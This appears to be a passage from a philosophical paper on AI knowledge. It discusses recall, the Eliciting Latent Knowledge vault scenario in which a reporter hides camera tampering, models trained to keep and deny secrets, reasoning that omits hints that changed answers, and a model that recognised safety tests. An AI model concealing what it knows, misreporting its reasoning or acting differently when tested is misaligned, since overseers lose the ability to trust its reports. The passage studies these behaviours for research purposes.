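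A model may fail to combine two facts from its weights because it can't recall both. In Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded. If it recalls each fact independently, it can recall both facts in only about 69 percent of pairs. In Du and colleagues' addition task, the older GPT-4o had to add three numbers from the prompt, and it got every sum right. The tasks differ too much for the gap between 69 and 100 percent to measure the effect of recall, but the gap fits the view that recall makes combining facts from the weights harder.

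Combining facts in a prompt is harder when they are far apart. When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts around the middle of a long text, Claude Haiku 4.5 could state 30 to 60 percent of them but often drew none of the right conclusions. Using a search program to select only a few passages doesn't necessarily help. On questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, the models in Xia's experiment did better with the full text than with selected passages.

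A question can also require one fact from the prompt and another from the weights. Minder and colleagues gave models prompts that redefined 5 as 9, then asked for (5 + 1) / 2. The answer that follows from the prompt is 5, but to get it a model has to apply arithmetic from its weights to the number in the prompt. Models did much worse on such problems than on questions whose answer they could copy from the prompt. Their training on the task hadn't included arithmetic, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a model that can repeat a statement from its prompt may be unable to reason with it, and testing only whether it can repeat the statement won't reveal this.

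### What the model in Case 3 knows

The description of Case 3 leaves open what else the model can do with the notice. The verdicts depend on this.

| What the model does | Standard theories | Information available for use | Topic and question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never states the notice's closing time, however someone asks | Knows neither what the notice states nor when the museum closes | Has the information for no task | In a position to know the closing time, but doesn't know it |
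| Copies the notice correctly, but tells visitors "five" | Knows what the notice states, but not when the museum closes | Has it for copying, but not for advising visitors | Knows the answer to "what does the notice state?", but not to "when does the museum close?" |
| Also answers "four" when told to go by the notice | The same, unless it comes to believe the notice | Has it for that task too | The same, because the instruction turns the question into one about the notice |

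Du and colleagues found that some small models can copy a text perfectly and still not use it, so the middle row is a realistic description of them. A model in that row could be reasonable to distrust the notice if the notice has no date and many reliable pages give five o'clock. But the museum closes at four, so the model's belief about the closing time is still false.

The model doesn't meet Clark and Chalmers's standard for belief either. They say Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street because he looks up the address in his notebook whenever he needs it. If he regularly set off for 51st Street without opening the notebook, the correct address inside would give them no reason to say he believed the museum was on 53rd.

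## Models that use a fact but do not report it

The model in Case 3 doesn't use a fact, while the model in Case 4 uses one but denies having it. In both cases the fact is missing from the output, and the user can't tell why from the output alone.

### Three reasons for silence

Suppose a user asks a model to plan a Sunday in a city, and the plan includes a museum but doesn't mention that it closes at 4:00. The model may be unable to retrieve the closing time from its weights or from a long prompt. It may be able to give the time when asked, but fail to use it in the plan and schedule the user's arrival for 4:30. Or it may use the closing time to end the visit at 3:50 without explaining why.

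| Reason for silence | Answer when someone asks for the closing time | Effect of a reminder or more thinking | Effect on the plan if the closing time changes to three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure to retrieve | Wrong, or "I don't know" | May bring the fact back | None |
| Failure to connect | "Four" | Corrects the plan | None without the reminder |
| Silent use | "Four", or a denial | The plan is already right | The visit ends before three |

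The best way to tell whether a model can't retrieve a museum's closing time or is withholding it is to change the time and see whether the model's plan for a visit changes with it. Asking for the time isn't enough, because a model may say it doesn't know in both cases. A sensible plan isn't enough either, since a model might end every museum visit at ten to four out of habit. Changing the time is easy when it is in the prompt, but when it is in the weights, researchers have to edit the model or train another one on a different time.

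Case 4 includes only models that use a fact without reporting it. The recall failures in WikiProfile are mostly failures to retrieve a fact. The models that Du and colleagues tested could copy a text but not solve a problem with it, which is closer to a failure to connect.

### The diamond and the camera

AI safety researchers worry about models that use a fact without reporting it when people can't check the fact themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery. Its predictor uses the current camera picture and a proposed sequence of actions to compute what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

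Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the predicted video. But some sequences end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or with a camera that no longer shows the room. Their predicted videos look just as good, so the system may choose them. The predictions are still accurate, because the camera will show what looks like a diamond. The predictor seems to have inferred that the actions interfere with the camera, but the people judging the video don't know this.

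An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers could train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would give the same answers in this training. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. The *human simulator* uses the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would believe. The situations below are invented.

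| What happens | What the camera shows | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond | Yes | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief walks out with the diamond | An empty pedestal | Yes | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens | A crooked photograph | Yes | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
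| A thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a perfect false picture | The diamond | No | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its errors on labelled questions. Neither reporter makes an error in the first three rows, so training on them does not favour the direct translator. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator does better because it reproduces the mistake. Burns and colleagues' label-free probe had a similar weakness when it predicted Alice's opinion of a film instead of the opinion expressed in the review.

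Better data would rule out some reporters that simulate people, but not all. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would now make errors. But one that simulated a very thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would match the operator's labels and still miss tampering that no person would understand. Other proposals tried to expose a human simulator by testing whether it helps to predict people's answers. The Alignment Research Center replied in *ELK prize results* that a human simulator could take a scrambled form that doesn't help with such predictions, so a reporter that doesn't help isn't necessarily a direct translator.

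These arguments are about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails. They also say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. If they had to use present methods, they would train many different reporters and treat an action as dangerous if any of them reported tampering.

### What "knows" means in the vault

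Christiano and colleagues often put "know" in quotation marks, but they defend using the word. They argue that if the predictor hadn't known about the tampering, it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. This doesn't quite follow, because a predictor might have learned that the picture never changes after certain actions, without computing anything about the diamond. The argument is stronger if the forecast depends on details of the tampering, such as a flicker when the false picture starts. In their main example, they assume that the predictor represents the tampering. The predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and the tampering affects the probabilities it computes.

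"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" counts a reporter's answer as a clear failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. According to the report, the last condition is most likely to hold when a model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event but denies that the event happened. The report also sets aside borderline questions. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly robbed the vault, but it is less clear whether someone who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years has done so.

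An appendix to their report adds further signs of knowledge. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably accompany the fact, and this connection should help explain why the model's predictions succeed. In the case being judged, the predictions should also be better than they would have been if the fact had been false. This last condition resembles Nozick's requirement that a belief should depend on the fact, although none of the conditions refers to belief. They aren't meant as a definition, and people make the final judgment about whether a model knew something.

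Clear cases are enough to show that a training method fails. Someone who agrees with Shanahan that a bare model has no beliefs will deny that the predictor knows anything, but can still see that the system contains the information people need and that the human simulator doesn't report it. Showing that a method succeeds is harder to do without an account of knowledge, because it requires saying what an honest reporter should report.

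*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. In one of the Center's examples, a person may think of a diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad, while the predictor may have one variable for each point in space, which gives the material at that point. If a short calculation over these points would reveal where the diamond is, it is natural to say that the predictor knows. If the calculation took a year, the predictor would still have the information on Stalnaker's definition, but on a use-based account it wouldn't have it in time to help anyone. On the topic-sensitive account, the answer would also depend on whether a predictor with no variable for diamonds grasps what the question is about. A method that works only for short calculations would therefore be a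 full solution on one of these views and a partial one on another.

### Models trained to keep a secret

In the vault, the silent use is imaginary. Cywiński and colleagues produced it deliberately, so that they knew what each model was withholding. The model in Case 4 is one of three kinds they trained:

| Secret | Source of the secret | Test of whether the model uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A word, such as "gold" | Training conversations with hints about the word, which never contain it | When free to choose any word to hint at, does the model choose this one? |
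| An instruction, such as to reply in Polish | The prompt, which states it in code | Does the model follow coded instructions that were not in its training? |
| The user's gender | Training answers that suit one gender | Does it choose correctly between two answers when the choice depends on gender? |

On these tests, the same models without the extra training scored at or near chance. The other two kinds of trained model, like the one in Case 4, did about as well as untrained models that had the secret in their prompts. The questions about gender contained no clue to the right answer, so the trained model must have learned it in training. The evidence that the model used what it learned is less direct for the coded instructions, because the untrained model could already decode some of them.

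In another respect, though, the coded instructions are a better example than the user's gender, because the model's behaviour varies with the fact it conceals. The gender model failed Nozick's test and Stalnaker's because it behaves the same way with every user. That objection doesn't apply to the model with coded instructions, which replies in Polish when the code specifies Polish and in three sentences when the code specifies three sentences.

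The objection to the gender model may also be too strong. The researchers trained one version on answers for women and another on answers for men, and each learned the gender in its own data. Training therefore made the model sensitive to who its users are in general, but not to who is asking now. Similarly, a teacher at a girls' school knows that a girl wrote an unsigned essay, because no boys attend the school. The model in Case 4 may know its user's gender in the same way, if only women can use the service.

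To test whether the secrets could be recovered, the researchers gave a smaller language model one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of a recovery method, then asked it to guess the secret. Some methods worked only with the secret-keeping model's input and output text, while others read its hidden states. When the exchange began with a direct attempt to extract the secret, the best text-based methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender, but much less often for the secret word. Methods that read hidden states helped less.

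Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the results from hidden states were weaker because a model asked directly for its secret can refuse without retrieving it, so the secret is present in the hidden states during only some of the refusals. In an earlier draft, reading hidden states had looked far more effective for the secret word, but this was a side effect of training the models on little except the secret, and it disappeared when the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. The models acquired their secrets in a single round of training, so a secret that arises during ordinary training might be harder to find.

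### Hints that go unmentioned

Silent use also occurs in models that nobody trained to keep a secret. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. One kind appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29 percent of the runs with a hint.

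To test whether a model used a hint, Young compared its answers to the same question with and without the hint. Young turned off random sampling, so the hint was the likely cause of any change in the answer. Young then checked whether the model's thinking acknowledged the hint's influence.

| Cases in which a hint changed the answer | Share that acknowledged the hint |
| --- | --- |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of the 12 models | 39.7% |
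| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest | 89.9% |
| Hints that appealed to consistency, all models | 35.5% |
| Hints that appealed to agreement with the user, all models | 53.9% |

The design follows a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, who found, according to Young, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young found a wider range of rates, which suggests that low rates aren't inevitable in reasoning models. Training method predicted a model's acknowledgment rate better than model size did.

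These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young had earlier applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the resulting rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to agreement with the user, two of the methods gave the same classification only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the thinking but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their output. That is possible, but the hint may also be missing because a final answer is usually a summary that leaves out most of the thinking. The search also counts any mention of the hint, even if the model doesn't say that the hint made a difference.

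If a user suggests C and the right answer is B, the model can't know that the answer is C. It has used the fact that the user suggested C, which is in the prompt. The experiment doesn't show that the model also knows the suggestion changed its answer, because the prompt doesn't include what the model would have answered without the suggestion. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in which researchers secretly manipulated a cause of people's behaviour, and most of the people explained their behaviour without noticing the manipulation. A model that doesn't mention the suggestion may likewise be unaware of its own reasons rather than concealing them.

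Young cites a result in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but mentioned fewer than 2 percent of the helpful ones. This difference is hard to explain by ignorance alone. Perhaps the model discusses a misleading hint because it conflicts with the model's own reasoning, and doesn't mention a helpful hint because it agrees with that reasoning.

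*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses ordinary test questions without planted hints. It treats a model's reasoning as suspect when, for instance, the model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and defends each answer differently. Models trained to think were more faithful, but not entirely. Inconsistent answers like these suggest that something unstated influenced the model, but they don't show what it was. They are therefore weaker evidence than planted hints provide that a model used a particular fact.

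### What a model can put into words

A model might leave a fact unstated because the fact isn't in a form that it can state. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method to find the part of a hidden state that a model is ready to put into words. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer *l*, they measured how a small change in the hidden state *h*(*l*) affects the final hidden state at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives a table of numbers *J*(*l*):

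*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(*l*)

Multiplying *h*(*l*) by *J*(*l*) and converting the result into vocabulary scores in the usual way produces a ranked list of words. These are words that the hidden state tends to make the model say, now or later, across many situations. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers exchanged the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, such exchanges produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time.

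The method picks out a small part of the hidden state, which for a typical concept accounts for 6 or 7 percent of the variation in the model's representation. Still, when the researchers asked the model to think of an item and then name it, swapping this part put a different item among the five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5 percent.

Information outside this part can still guide the output. In one experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it was using a count of the characters. But no numbers appeared in the list of words, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, numbers did appear in the list, and the same replacement changed the answer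 from 46 to 65. The results were similar across 11 passages.

So a model can use a fact that is absent from the list of words and still report it when asked. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language companion, compares processing outside the list to the way the brain adjusts posture. This comparison needs care when applied to line lengths, because the model can report them on request. A fact would be tacit in a stronger sense if no question could bring it into the list. Failing to find a fact in the list doesn't prove that it is tacit in this sense, because the method mainly detects single-token concepts and the researchers describe it as approximate and incomplete.

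The same fact can also affect different outputs through different internal pathways. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in this part of its hidden states. The model then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A model's report about a text can therefore differ from the information that guides its writing, even without any training in concealment.

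Gurnee and colleagues also found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the list during some safety tests, even when the model's output didn't mention that it was being tested. This suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing those words' directions could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown, so the recognition had apparently been affecting what it did. In one way, this is closer to silent use than Case 4, because nobody had trained the model to hide what it recognised.

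### Does silence count against knowledge?

None of the theories discussed so far makes reporting a fact a condition of knowing it. A witness who saw Claire take the diamonds and tells the police that she saw nothing still knows who took them. Silence can only be evidence that knowledge is missing, and how strong the evidence is depends on how likely silence would be in either case:

strength = Pr(silence | the model lacks the fact) / Pr(silence | the model has the fact)

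Suppose an ordinary assistant fails to name a capital 95 percent of the time when it lacks the fact and 5 percent of the time when it has it. A failure is then 19 times as likely if the assistant lacks the fact, so it is strong evidence that the assistant lacks it. If developers have trained a model to deny knowing the user's gender in every conversation, the model will almost always deny it whether or not it knows, so the denial is not evidence that it lacks the fact.

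Whether a person who fails to report a fact still knows it depends on why they fail. Someone who can't think of a neighbour's name at lunch but remembers it unprompted at dinner knew it at lunch, in the ordinary sense of the word. If no hint or amount of time ever brings the name back, we say that they have forgotten it. Failing to apply a fact is even weaker evidence of not knowing it. A man who walks to the library on a Sunday, finds it closed and says "Of course, it's Sunday" knew all along that it closes on Sundays. By this standard, a model that gives a museum's closing time on request knows it, even if it doesn't take that time into account when planning the day.

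Tacit cases are harder because, without a report, it can be unclear which fact a person or model has. A cyclist who steers left to begin a right turn may do so only out of habit. The model in Case 4 might likewise have learned separate habits, such as recommending certain health checks, without representing the user as a woman. Its success on questions outside its training and the recovery of the secret in words both count against this. Separate habits would not explain why the model produces the right word for the user's gender, whereas one shared representation would explain both the word and the advice.

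This makes the model more like the witness than the cyclist, but calling its denial a lie is a stronger claim. A liar says something she believes to be false, usually to mislead. If the secret is absent from the hidden states during some of the model's refusals, those refusals may be closer to a rehearsed reply. A hotel receptionist, for example, can learn to tell every caller that she has no information about any guest, without thinking of anyone in particular. If a caller asks about a man she checked in an hour ago, her reply is still false, and she still knows that he is upstairs.
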